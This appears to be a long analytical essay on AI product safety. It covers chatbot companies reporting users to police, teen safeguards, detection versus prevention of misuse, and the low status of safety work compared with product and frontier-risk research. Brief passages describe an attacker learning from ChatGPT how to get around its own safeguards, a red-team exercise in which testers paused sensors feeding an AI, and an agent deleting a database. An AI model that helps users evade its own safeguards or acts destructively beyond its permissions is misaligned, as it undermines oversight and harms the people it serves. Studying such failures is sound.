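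Two cases from 2026 show how much can depend on evidence from outside the chat. In the first, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers then checked on the woman, who had her own screenshots of threats and harassment. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that cites USA Today, he pleaded guilty to three charges in August and got eight years' probation. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none. Some of what he typed was apparently false, but the woman was in real trouble, and OpenAI's report led the police to check on her.

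The second case is less clear. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI's information reached Brazil's Ministry of Justice through the FBI. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only the farmer's half of the conversation.

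In Florida, too, the police saw only the user's messages. Without the replies, a judge cannot tell whether a man brought up a killing himself, took up the chatbot's suggestion, or was writing fiction at its prompting. Sending the whole exchange would not violate anyone else's privacy, so the omission seems to protect only the company.

Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) cites two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. A company that may be the victim has an obvious reason to report a threat, but it also has a clear conflict of interest in deciding whether the threat is credible.

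### Protecting teenagers and treating adults as adults

Altman ranked the values in September 2025, writing that OpenAI would put "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens." An adult who asked for flirtatious talk should get it, and an adult writing a story that depicted a suicide should get help, but a teenager should get neither. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. When unsure of a user's age, it would assume the user was under 18.

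That last choice puts part of the burden on adults, because OpenAI has to estimate everyone's age to find the teenagers. Since August 2026, it has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be a minor in a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. An adult placed there by mistake can confirm their age through a contractor called Persona, but has to give up some privacy to get back some freedom. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many adults this affects.

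Adults have also waited longer for the freedom they were promised. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations from December, but OpenAI missed that date. Meanwhile, the protections for teenagers have kept growing. Under the October 2026 changes, teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems if someone could misuse it, even when nothing suggests a violent purpose. A 17-year-old who asks how a burglar alarm works for a school project may therefore get less information than an 18-year-old classmate.

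OpenAI also argues against barring teenagers from AI. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week, and compares a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until adulthood. The figure covers only teenagers who already use ChatGPT, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also have very different conversations with it.

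Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas. If the group is right, some adults are putting up with a stricter system while teenagers get less protection than OpenAI intended, even though the company ranked safety first.

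Tech Policy Press asks whether teen safety and privacy are zero-sum, and some designs give families some of each. Parents who link their OpenAI account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert includes only the information parents need to help. Since July 2026, OpenAI also notifies these parents if it closes the teenager's account over violence. Even a short alert can do harm if the parent is the cause of the distress, and reviewers who see only the chat may not know that.

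### Rules that abusers can read

A user who could lose an account or get a visit from the police has a strong claim to know the rules beforehand. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders find bad ones, as the reaction to Meta's standards on romantic chats with children showed. However, abusers can use published rules to avoid detection. If a company announced that it reports only threats that name a target, a weapon and a date, a careful attacker would leave out the date to avoid being reported.

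OpenAI's looser criteria partly solve this problem, because there is no longer a fixed list of details to avoid. But an honest user can't predict what will lead to a report. Someone who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them might reasonably decide not to mention them, even though the chatbot might have pointed that person to help. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for either of its referrals.

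Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A safety team can likewise publish its rules, the penalties, and the kinds of evidence its reviewers consider, while keeping secret the signals and exact scores that trigger a review. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier is harder to replace than a leaked key. An attacker can also find a filter's limits by trying many wordings, even if the company publishes nothing.

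OpenAI follows roughly this division with its rules on teenagers. It has released a set of teen safety policies that other developers can copy and adapt, and says that they do not reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards. Secrecy did not protect the safeguards in the Tumbler Ridge case. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites an American journalist's finding that the attacker learned from the chatbot itself how to get around them.

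### Whether detection matters more than prevention

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, argues that prevention is essential but detection is even more critical in truly dangerous settings. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, he borrows a remark from his former colleague Butler Lampson that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock.

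Barak mainly argues that a refusal doesn't stop a determined person. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon and gets no help from a chatbot will look elsewhere, so the aim should be to find that person. Barak also argues that when a question has both good and bad uses, as some biology questions do, the model usually can't tell which users have a beneficial purpose, even if 90 percent of them do. An investigator with more context might be able to.

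Barak adds that detection improves the defender's odds, because an attacker has to escape it on every attempt but needs to get past refusals only once. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, and an attacker makes 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one answer would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). A detector that caught only 10 percent of attempts would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that evades the detector once may evade it every time, but detection's advantage can be large.

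Detection also lets a company flag cases at a lower threshold. Barak argues that a false alarm doesn't spoil anyone's answer, so the only downside is the resources spent investigating it. This argument leaves out the loss of privacy, because in many investigations a stranger reads private messages, and when real cases are rare, nearly all of those messages are innocent. Later in the post, Barak acknowledges a tension between monitoring and privacy, and suggests that models running on people's own devices may be part of the answer. But a company can't monitor those models, so this protects privacy by giving up some detection.

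When harm can be reversed, detecting misuse afterwards can largely replace screening every user in advance. A shop that can cancel a fraudulent refund the next morning gains little by questioning every customer before issuing one. Spam, fake reviews and many scams against companies are similar, as long as someone acts on the alerts.

Detection can prevent irreversible harm only if the first visible sign leaves enough time for someone to intervene. The Florida man talked about killing for weeks, and the police reached him before he acted. But an AI agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database in seconds, before the owner can respond to an alarm. An alarm is also too late once a model has given a weapon-maker the one missing detail they needed. In such cases, prevention has to come first, because detection can at best limit what happens next.

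The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't fit neatly on either side. OpenAI detected the user eight months before an irreversible act, which is when an alarm should be most valuable, but the alarm failed because nobody outside the company learned of it. The June 2026 alert before the Hugging Face break-in failed in much the same way. A company that takes Barak's advice therefore has to pay staff to respond to alarms, and it has to decide in advance what they may do. Otherwise it will collect warnings that nobody acts on and that become evidence in a lawsuit.

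### Who should decide

Companies make nearly all of these choices. Their staff have the evidence and can act within hours, which no legislature can. But staff also have an interest in the result, and they may not agree among themselves. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations about responsible AI work. They found that both top-down and bottom-up structures placed burdens on staff that kept them from upholding responsible AI values, and that conflicts between values made this worse. The interviews took place in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, but the reported argument at OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge account sounds much like what the practitioners described.

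A reasonable division would leave individual cases to companies and give the public more say over which harms to accept. Legislatures already do this in other areas. For example, they decide which professionals must report suspected child abuse, and they protect those who report in good faith. A law on chatbots could set the standard for reporting a user to the police, require the company to send both sides of the conversation, and limit how long it may keep a flagged chat. Staff would still have to estimate how likely a threat is to be real, but the company would no longer decide alone how many mistaken police visits are acceptable. But a law that punished only missed threats could make things worse, because companies would report almost everything.

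Appeals correct some of the mistakes. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions and reviews the appeals itself. A successful appeal restores an account and shows the company where a rule or filter is wrong. But appeals reveal only the errors that someone notices and has the energy to contest, and a user who gets a vague answer may never learn that a filter caused it. Appeals also can't undo 54 days in custody or help the victims of harm that went undetected.

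Outside bodies can hear some of these disputes. Meta pays for an Oversight Board and has agreed to follow its decisions on individual posts, and European law gives users of online platforms access to certified dispute bodies. Either model could be adapted for chatbot bans, but both are too slow for threats of violence. For those, it would be more realistic to have an independent review afterwards of which threats were reported and which were not.

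Published error rates would let outsiders see which mistakes a company prefers. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on its findings. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats ended automatically or the error rate of its age estimates. A useful report would include the share of appeals that succeed, the share of referrals that the police considered unfounded, and the number of cases that reviewers escalated but managers declined to report. That last figure is missing from the Tumbler Ridge debate.

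The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT's search function under that law, using standard templates that allow comparison between companies. Reported error rates may still be too low if companies judge their own mistakes leniently.

An outside reviewer could read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to check the labels and whether the company was right to read those conversations. The people in the sample would lose a little more privacy, but keeping the sample small, removing names and binding reviewers to secrecy would limit the loss. A small sample would work reasonably well for bans and refusals, which are common. It would hardly ever include the rarest and worst cases, so the reviewer would need to see all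 of those.

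## Why companies give this work less money and credit

Alerts, appeals and safety plans help only if a company pays people to run them and lets those people act on what they find. Researchers have interviewed people who do this work since about 2019, and many of their complaints have stayed the same. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

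That is about three-quarters of the studies, but the share of companies could be different. Some of the studies may have drawn on the same large firms, and a researcher who asks about difficulties will usually hear about some. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because it recurs from 2019 to 2025 in studies with different samples and topics.

### Short of staff, but less improvised than before

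Practitioners in many of these studies describe their teams as severely understaffed. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, which leaves few of them to test for bias or work out why a model gave a particular answer. Designers and policy specialists are also scarce, and they often feel insecure in their jobs. Staff fill the gaps by working beyond their roles, which many studies cite as a major cause of burnout.

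The product team usually sets the timetable and the budget. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they had time only for surface-level checks, and leaders often pushed back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners told researchers that their colleagues avoid this work and choose projects with more resources, which presumably makes the shortage worse. Start-ups have the most trouble, because a firm struggling to survive has little time for anything else.

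Deng and colleagues also found progress. Some of the earlier studies describe staff who discovered bias by accident or began a check after a casual conversation. Since 2023, practitioners have more often described specialised jobs and routine procedures for fairness testing. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

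Safety work can improve while falling further behind product work, so the progress and the complaints can both be accurate. This happens, for example, when a company doubles its safety staff but triples its product staff.

### Nobody sees the harm that did not happen

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why most ordinary businesses get so little from well-known methods for improving operations, such as lean production. They argued that the methods are seldom at fault. A manager who needs more output this month can have people work harder and skip maintenance. The damage appears much later, when few people connect it with the skipped maintenance, and the company praises whoever works through the night to repair it.

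The same thing could happen at the shoe shop whose email agent sent customers' addresses to strangers. Everyone would thank the person on call who stopped the agent on Saturday morning. If an engineer had instead prevented the incident by testing the update with two customers on Friday afternoon, the staff would remember only that the update went out an hour late.

Companies often can't tell from their data who deserves credit for the absence of incidents. Suppose a company can expect one serious incident every ten years, and its safety team eliminates the risk. A year without an incident proves very little, because about 90 percent of years would have been quiet anyway. Even ten quiet years in a row would have had a 37 percent chance of happening without the team. That chance falls to 5 percent only after about 30 quiet years, and few executives will wait that long to set a budget. The effect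 of safety work on common harms is easier to measure. DoorDash, for example, handles so many messages that it could see a fall in verbal abuse within a reasonable time.

The problem came up repeatedly in interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), held between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Even when an ethics team's advice had changed a product, the team found it hard to say what harm the change had averted, especially with new technology whose uses nobody could predict. As a result, teams struggled constantly to keep their funding. One participant said that preventing harm would not get priority "until executives truly see the damage."

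An executive may reasonably doubt the value of a safety team, because a year without incidents looks the same whether the team is excellent or unnecessary. The team can make some of its work visible by recording each fault it found before launch, how the fault would have affected a customer, and who repaired it. It can also plant faults in a test system and report how many its controls catch. These records show that the controls work, but not how much harm would have reached customers without them.

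### Rewards go to what a company can measure

Even a company that wants both new features and careful testing can get too little testing by rewarding people for features. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. A strong reward for the tasks that are easier to measure makes the employee work harder at them, partly by taking time from the rest.

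Suppose an engineer has ten weeks. Each new feature takes one week, is worth $10,000 to the company and earns the engineer a $1,000 bonus. Each of the first three weeks spent testing for failures prevents $20,000 of harm on average, and further testing prevents no more. Nobody can see the harm that the tests prevented, so testing earns no bonus.

| | Ten weeks on features | Seven weeks on features, three on testing |
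|---|---|---|
| Engineer's bonus | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Value of the features | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Harm prevented | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total value to the company, before the bonus | $100,000 | $130,000 |

An engineer who wants the larger bonus does no testing, and the company loses $30,000 in value even though its own figures show a very productive quarter. A bonus for each test would not solve the problem, because the engineer could write a hundred easy tests.

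The company might do better to replace the bonus with a fixed salary, so that the engineer no longer loses money by testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employment contracts so often specify fixed wages, even where an employer has good measures of output and staff respond strongly to bonuses. This works only if the engineer is willing to test without extra pay.

Another solution is to divide the work. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) describes firms that narrow jobs because workers would otherwise neglect the tasks that pay badly. Firms have less reason to do this when moral standards already motivate the workers. A separate safety team fits this logic because its members don't build features, so no feature bonus draws them away from safety work. But an executive then makes the same comparison when dividing the budget between a team with ten new features and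 a team whose best result is a quarter without incidents.

Interviews suggest that companies do neglect this work in practice. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019 and mostly in the United States. Their employers mainly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams often had to report their results as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when these had little to do with the harm in question. Some thought a misleading measure was worse than none.

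Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. They had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by spending time on it. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated, without extra pay, possible bias in models that were about to go live. That work may well have hurt the volunteers' reviews.

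Measurement also affects which harms a team considers. Three of the practitioners whom Varanasi and Goyal interviewed described setting aside values that had no benchmark, including non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. Interpreting a model's output, by contrast, had established techniques and scores. Even so, people who proposed new ways to interpret a model found that colleagues negotiated for accuracy instead, which was easier to compute and took fewer resources.

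### A delay that everyone can count

Safety staff become most visible when they ask for more time. Suppose a new feature should earn $1 million a week, and the safety team wants to delay it for two weeks of testing, at a cost of $2 million. If the failure they fear would cost $50 million, the tests are worth the delay only if they lower its probability by more than 4 percentage points. The weekly earnings are in the sales forecast, but often nobody knows how much the tests would lower the probability. A manager who launches on time may be right, since tests that lower it by only 1 point would cost more than they save. But the manager may also have left out most of the $50 million because it would fall on people who are not customers.

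Product teams at the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study typically worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while the ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. Work that took longer than the current plan was easy to postpone repeatedly. One participant contrasted a typical ethics argument with a promise to add 20 percent to the company's main target by the end of the third quarter, which is more persuasive in a planning meeting.

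A team that brings in no revenue is also an obvious target for cuts. Several of the study's participants lost their jobs shortly before or after they were interviewed. When a senior ethics employee at one company lost a full-time job, a volunteer informally took on some of the work. But technology companies were cutting many kinds of staff at the time, and the study did not compare ethics teams with others.

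The pressure is probably greatest when testing comes last. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems to find faults, or did closely related work. They reported that red teaming often began after the developers had finished the software, and sometimes just before release. A serious fault found that late is expensive to repair and delays the release, so the company has a reason to hope the testers find nothing.

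One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester worked on weather prediction software. The testers got it to produce invented disasters, which managers at first thought might make good publicity on social media. Then the testers got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders had no way to repair the fault, and the furious managers ordered the testers to stop. These are the testers' accounts, and their managers might describe the events differently.

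### Finding a fault without the power to fix it

One company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had well-developed guidelines and formal release procedures. Yet an applied scientist there joined the work on a major product three months before its launch and was told to do what was possible in that time. The implied message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ethics teams in the study had much more control over measuring a problem than over repairing it. Unlike a measurement, a repair may disrupt someone's plans by removing a feature they want to sell. In one dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict what users could enter into a generative AI product and what it could produce. The product team refused to limit that function but accepted stricter rules elsewhere as a compromise. Participants at different companies also said that people inside the company had already known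 about some of the faults that dominated the news after a generative AI launch, but that the company had not made repairing them a priority.

Another participant's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look around the company for teams that would let it help. Those that agreed tended to have someone with a personal interest in ethics and some spare time. A company that relies on such invitations may do its most thorough safety work on products whose teams were already careful.

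It can also be unclear which team is responsible. One person whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that new fairness concerns ran into the question "Whose job is this?" The question gets harder when several firms build a product together. The maker of a language model may not see how a bank's customers use the finished loan app, and the bank may not know how the maker trained the model. A supplier that wants to check the app for bias may need personal data that the bank holds. Each company then has a fairly good argument that the other should pay.

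Varanasi and Goyal describe a firm that was building a model to manage street lighting for a client. Its staff wanted to give priority to areas with more crime, where a blackout would be most dangerous. The client replied that vandals in those areas would only damage the lights again, and repairs would pile up. The proposal ended up in a backlog, and the staff stopped asking.

People disagree about whether companies should respond by giving safety staff a veto. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 groups discussed what a company should change. Several wanted people at various levels to be able to stop an AI system, regardless of other considerations. But many people in the later ethics study did not want the final decision and saw their job as giving product teams accurate information. One said product managers should decide, because they also had to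 consider cost and what the model did for its users.

A product manager gets the credit for a launch and may have moved to another job by the time a harm appears, which is an incentive to launch. A safety reviewer with an absolute veto would have an incentive to block launches, because the company would blame the reviewer for an incident but hardly anyone would notice a useful product that never appeared. A reasonable arrangement would let the reviewer delay a launch for a fixed period and let a named executive end the delay by recording the reasons. The executive could still make a bad decision, but would find it harder to claim later that nobody had mentioned the risk.

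### Work that nobody can show

Researchers build reputations by publishing, but people in product safety engineering often can't publish because their best evidence is users' private messages, attacks that still work, or images that are illegal to possess. Rakova and colleagues interviewed one person who said that problems specific to one product may not have enough research merit for a paper. They comment that the lack of recognition may discourage researchers from investigating real problems in products.

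Companies also have their own reasons for secrecy. Ren and colleagues point out that publishing red-teaming results can damage a company's reputation. A tester who finds many serious faults may therefore have nothing to show the next employer, while a colleague who improved the model's score on a public benchmark has a published paper. Companies can choose to disclose some of this work. DoorDash described its message filter's errors in detail, and OpenAI published the weaknesses of its classifier for abuse images. The engineers behind such reports can get some public credit for careful work.

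### Model building and everything else

Technical fields give some tasks more status than others. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and parts of Africa. The paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," is a quote from one of them. Almost all the practitioners had seen poor data cause trouble later in a project, often after a long delay. Data work had low status even though they worked in high-stakes areas such as health and lending.

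A reviewer's labels, a filter's test cases and a list of past incidents are all data work. Early studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that practitioners regarded labelling as less prestigious, outsourced it and showed little appreciation of the labellers' skill. More recent studies describe some companies that have revised labellers' pay and offered mental health support, which matters especially to people who review disturbing material.

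Maintenance is undervalued in a similar way. Rakova and colleagues heard that some organisations reward complex technical solutions even when the problem doesn't need them. At the shoe shop, an engineer could train a new classifier to detect suspicious refunds, or change one setting so that the agent can't refund more than $1,000 a day. The setting might prevent more harm, but the classifier would look more impressive in the engineer's application for promotion.

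The people who do the work often have little standing. One red team in Ren and colleagues' study had six junior testers facing seventeen senior engineers, and another consisted entirely of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which colleagues treated ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often left them to women or other underrepresented staff. It is unclear whether companies give the work to junior people because they consider it unimportant, or take it less seriously because junior people do it.

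People seem to get more credit for this work when they have a job title for it. Varanasi and Goyal compared their interviewees with the "ethics owners" of an earlier study, whose duties were clearly defined and counted towards their careers. Interviewees who had taken on similar tasks informally found that colleagues saw the work as "administrative" and did not appreciate it. A couple of them gave it up because they could not combine it with their own jobs.

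### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who do this work or something close to it. They know it best, but they also benefit if others consider it important, and people in accounting or customer service might also say that their work is undervalued. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two included controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria. The review inconsistently reports the share of studies with American participants, as about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another. Only nine studies had participants from Asia.

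The studies also contain very little direct evidence about money, because they report what people said about their budgets rather than the budgets themselves. To show that a company undervalues this work, researchers would want to compare promotion rates, pay and staff numbers between teams, along with how often product teams fixed the faults that reviewers found. Even then, a pay gap might not mean that the company values its safety staff less, because few people can train a leading model and it may have to pay them more. Safety work could also receive less money than product development and still have enough.

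Much of the research concerns fairness and explainability in systems that predict or classify. Staff who hunt for fraud or answer urgent reports of violence may find it easier to get money and credit, because the harm is obvious and often hurts the company too. Deng and colleagues write that studies of generative AI were still scarce in August 2025, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, at least, spends heavily on the safety model that Stamos described, but that spending isn't evidence of who gets promoted.

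Few studies compare product safety engineering with frontier-risk research, and none of the interview studies described here was designed to. Some of the causes apply to both. Nobody gets visible credit for preventing a catastrophe, and the statistical problem is worse for an event that may never have occurred. Invisible prevention can therefore help explain why safety work in general gets less credit than product development, but not why one kind of safety work would rank below another. Differences in publishing and in the prestige of technical research are more plausible explanations for that, but nobody has measured them well.

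### What has raised the work's standing

Regulation seems to have helped most. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, one participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Under a legal duty, a company faces a possible fine from a regulator instead of a speculative harm. Deng and colleagues found that companies often create jobs and write policies even before a law takes effect. But regulation helps only with what the law covers, and the new American laws on reporting AI incidents leave out most failures of ordinary products.

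A legal minimum can also become the goal. A domain expert in Ren and colleagues' study tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on an official list. This test could easily miss a harm that involved none of the terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry, so it aimed to be the "second least". The engineer thought that being the safest would make the experience worse for customers.

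Practitioners in two recent studies said that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once their companies could see that customers wanted it. Such customer pressure should work best when a failure hurts the buyer, as when a bank's loan app breaks the law. It works less well for applicants the bank wrongly refuses, because they didn't choose the app and can't switch to another supplier.

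Public incidents can change priorities within days. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees raised the prospect of one in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a fault. During a crisis, ethics teams had unusual freedom to change a product. One engineer built a way to distinguish between kinds of sensitive content for a period of high risk, and it later grew into a broader project. But when companies fund this work in response to headlines, the money goes to the last failure and none goes to harms that journalists haven't heard about.

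Performance targets and compulsory reviews are less dramatic but probably last longer. Some ethics teams agreed on joint targets with product teams, so that both would benefit from fixing a problem. Others introduced an optional release review, spent months persuading people to attend, and later got leaders to make it compulsory. Several companies added measures of fairness or toxic language to the software they already used to compare versions of a product. Engineers then saw these measures beside business results without asking for them, although some product teams still did nothing about bad scores.

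Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to these targets too. If a company rewards staff for completing documents, they will complete documents, whether or not the documents are useful. If it asks them to close 95 percent of alerts within a day, some will close difficult alerts as false alarms. A manager can reduce the problem by having someone reopen a random sample of closed alerts, but the company must pay for that person's time too.

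Practitioners often win support by arguing that safety protects profit by keeping customers' trust and avoiding lawsuits. Critics reply that a company that does safety work for its reputation will do the parts outsiders can see, and may stop there. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed a research director who worried that explanations of a model's output would persuade people to trust the software whether or not it deserved trust. Other interviewees described their own work as a "band-aid".

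Research on older fields gives the critics some support. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Where the laws were vague, companies created offices and procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance even if little else had changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result in AI "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release. One product manager told them that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. Another participant's team worked on transparency for users until the company moved it to legal compliance.

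The objection is strongest where the people at risk have no influence over the company, such as a small group of users or a target of harassment. Arguments about profit will rarely protect them, so they need a law or a leader who cares. In other cases, the critics may expect too much. Many practitioners in the early studies had done no fairness testing, and even a dull compulsory checklist would have been an improvement. A checklist also gives later reviewers something to enforce.

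Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for less paperwork and more evidence of decisions. A company would have to explain the trade-offs it made and show what it did about each risk it found. For the loan app, a regulator could ask how many consultants the bank refused because of the error in job length, and how many of those refusals it has since reversed.

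## Whether the work deserves more standing relative to frontier-risk research

Product safety staff often lose arguments over money and time to the people who build features. That doesn't show that they also rank below the researchers who study catastrophic risk, since a company could neglect both groups. There is much less evidence on how the two groups compare in standing.

### Who gives frontier-risk research its prestige

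The clearest signs of prestige come from young researchers and philanthropists. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

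Federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which aims to make AI act in accordance with human values. Most organisations in the field therefore depend on private donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Alignment has only recently gained standing in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". It is now popular with computer science students.

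These figures don't show that product safety engineering has less prestige. A twentyfold rise measures how fast interest grew from a small base, and Transformer gives no matching figure for trust and safety jobs. People also enter the two fields differently. MATS trains people for research, while an abuse investigator usually learns on the job. Grants are a poor comparison too, because a philanthropist who respects a bank's safety work still has little reason to fund it when the bank can afford it.

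Counting papers has a similar problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count is more than two years old, and it leaves out work on reducing the risks of systems already in use, which is most of what product safety engineers do. It does show that the fields are hard to separate. About 39 percent of the papers concerned better ways to train models on human feedback. Researchers first developed that technique for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to pay for it.

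Neither these two sources nor the interview studies of responsible AI staff compare pay, promotions or computing budgets for product safety and frontier-risk teams at the same company. Frontier-risk research probably has more prestige among the donors and young researchers who care most about AI safety, but it is much less clear whether it has more inside companies.

Frontier-risk researchers also complain of commercial pressure. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from it, but that staying insulated is probably harder now. Another former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish wondered why they should start a project. Frontier-risk researchers may find it easier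 to publish than abuse investigators, whose evidence is often private messages, but inside a company this advantage is smaller than it appears.

### The argument under a job advertisement

Dave Orr moved from safety work at Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team. In his 2025 recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, he described the jobs as "very high impact". One commenter replied that most people who could do them could do something even better, such as working on misalignment. The reply is a short, fairly strong case for ranking frontier-risk research higher, even though the jobs dealt with dangerous misuse rather than everyday abuse.

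The commenter measured impact by "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and made four points. Misuse poses less of this risk than misalignment. Misuse through a company's own service is also much closer to being solved, or at least to being solvable with few resources. Even a perfect solution would not stop people from misusing a stolen or freely downloadable model without the company's filters. Most of the risk from misuse through company services comes from firms other than Anthropic, which would probably not benefit from Anthropic's fixes, whereas research on misalignment might help several firms.

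Some invented numbers show how these steps multiply. Suppose misalignment accounts for 60 units of catastrophic risk and misuse for 20. If a quarter of the misuse risk comes through companies' own services, that part is 5 units, and if Anthropic's share of it is a fifth, the Safeguards team can affect 1 unit. If an extra employee would remove the same small percentage of the risk within reach in either area, they would reduce risk 60 times as much by working on misalignment as by joining the Safeguards team.

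Orr fully endorsed work on alignment and did not dispute the ranking. He replied that companies influence one another, and that at Google DeepMind he had been "meaningfully influenced" by what Anthropic did. When someone asked whether Anthropic would keep sharing the research behind its safeguards, he said it planned to. Another participant thought the main reason to take the job was that its methods, and perhaps its effect on policy, might transfer to misalignment. Still, they advised people who care mainly about misalignment to prefer Anthropic's alignment science team, unless they had a strong comparative advantage or a particularly exciting project elsewhere.

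The same invented numbers show how much each reply could matter:

| Assumption | Risk the safeguards employee can affect | Advantage of misalignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes stay at Anthropic | 1 | 60 times |
| Every company copies the fixes | 5 | 12 times |
| Every company copies them, and the work is also a tenth as useful against misalignment as direct research | 5 + 6 = 11 | About 5.5 times |

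Transfer to misalignment adds more than stopping all misuse through every company's service, which is why someone worried about misalignment would consider it the main argument. But misalignment work still scores higher in every row, because the calculation starts with 60 units of risk from misalignment. If that figure were 6, the two jobs would be almost equal in the last row.

Two of the commenter's steps are weaker than they look. The first concerns downloadable models. In a separate discussion, Orr argued that the companies behind these models keep up largely by distilling the leading models, which means training on their answers. If so, finding the accounts that copy those answers could also slow the spread of models without filters. Anthropic found such accounts in February 2026 through ordinary abuse detection, which may have affected a part of the risk that the commenter considered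 out of reach.

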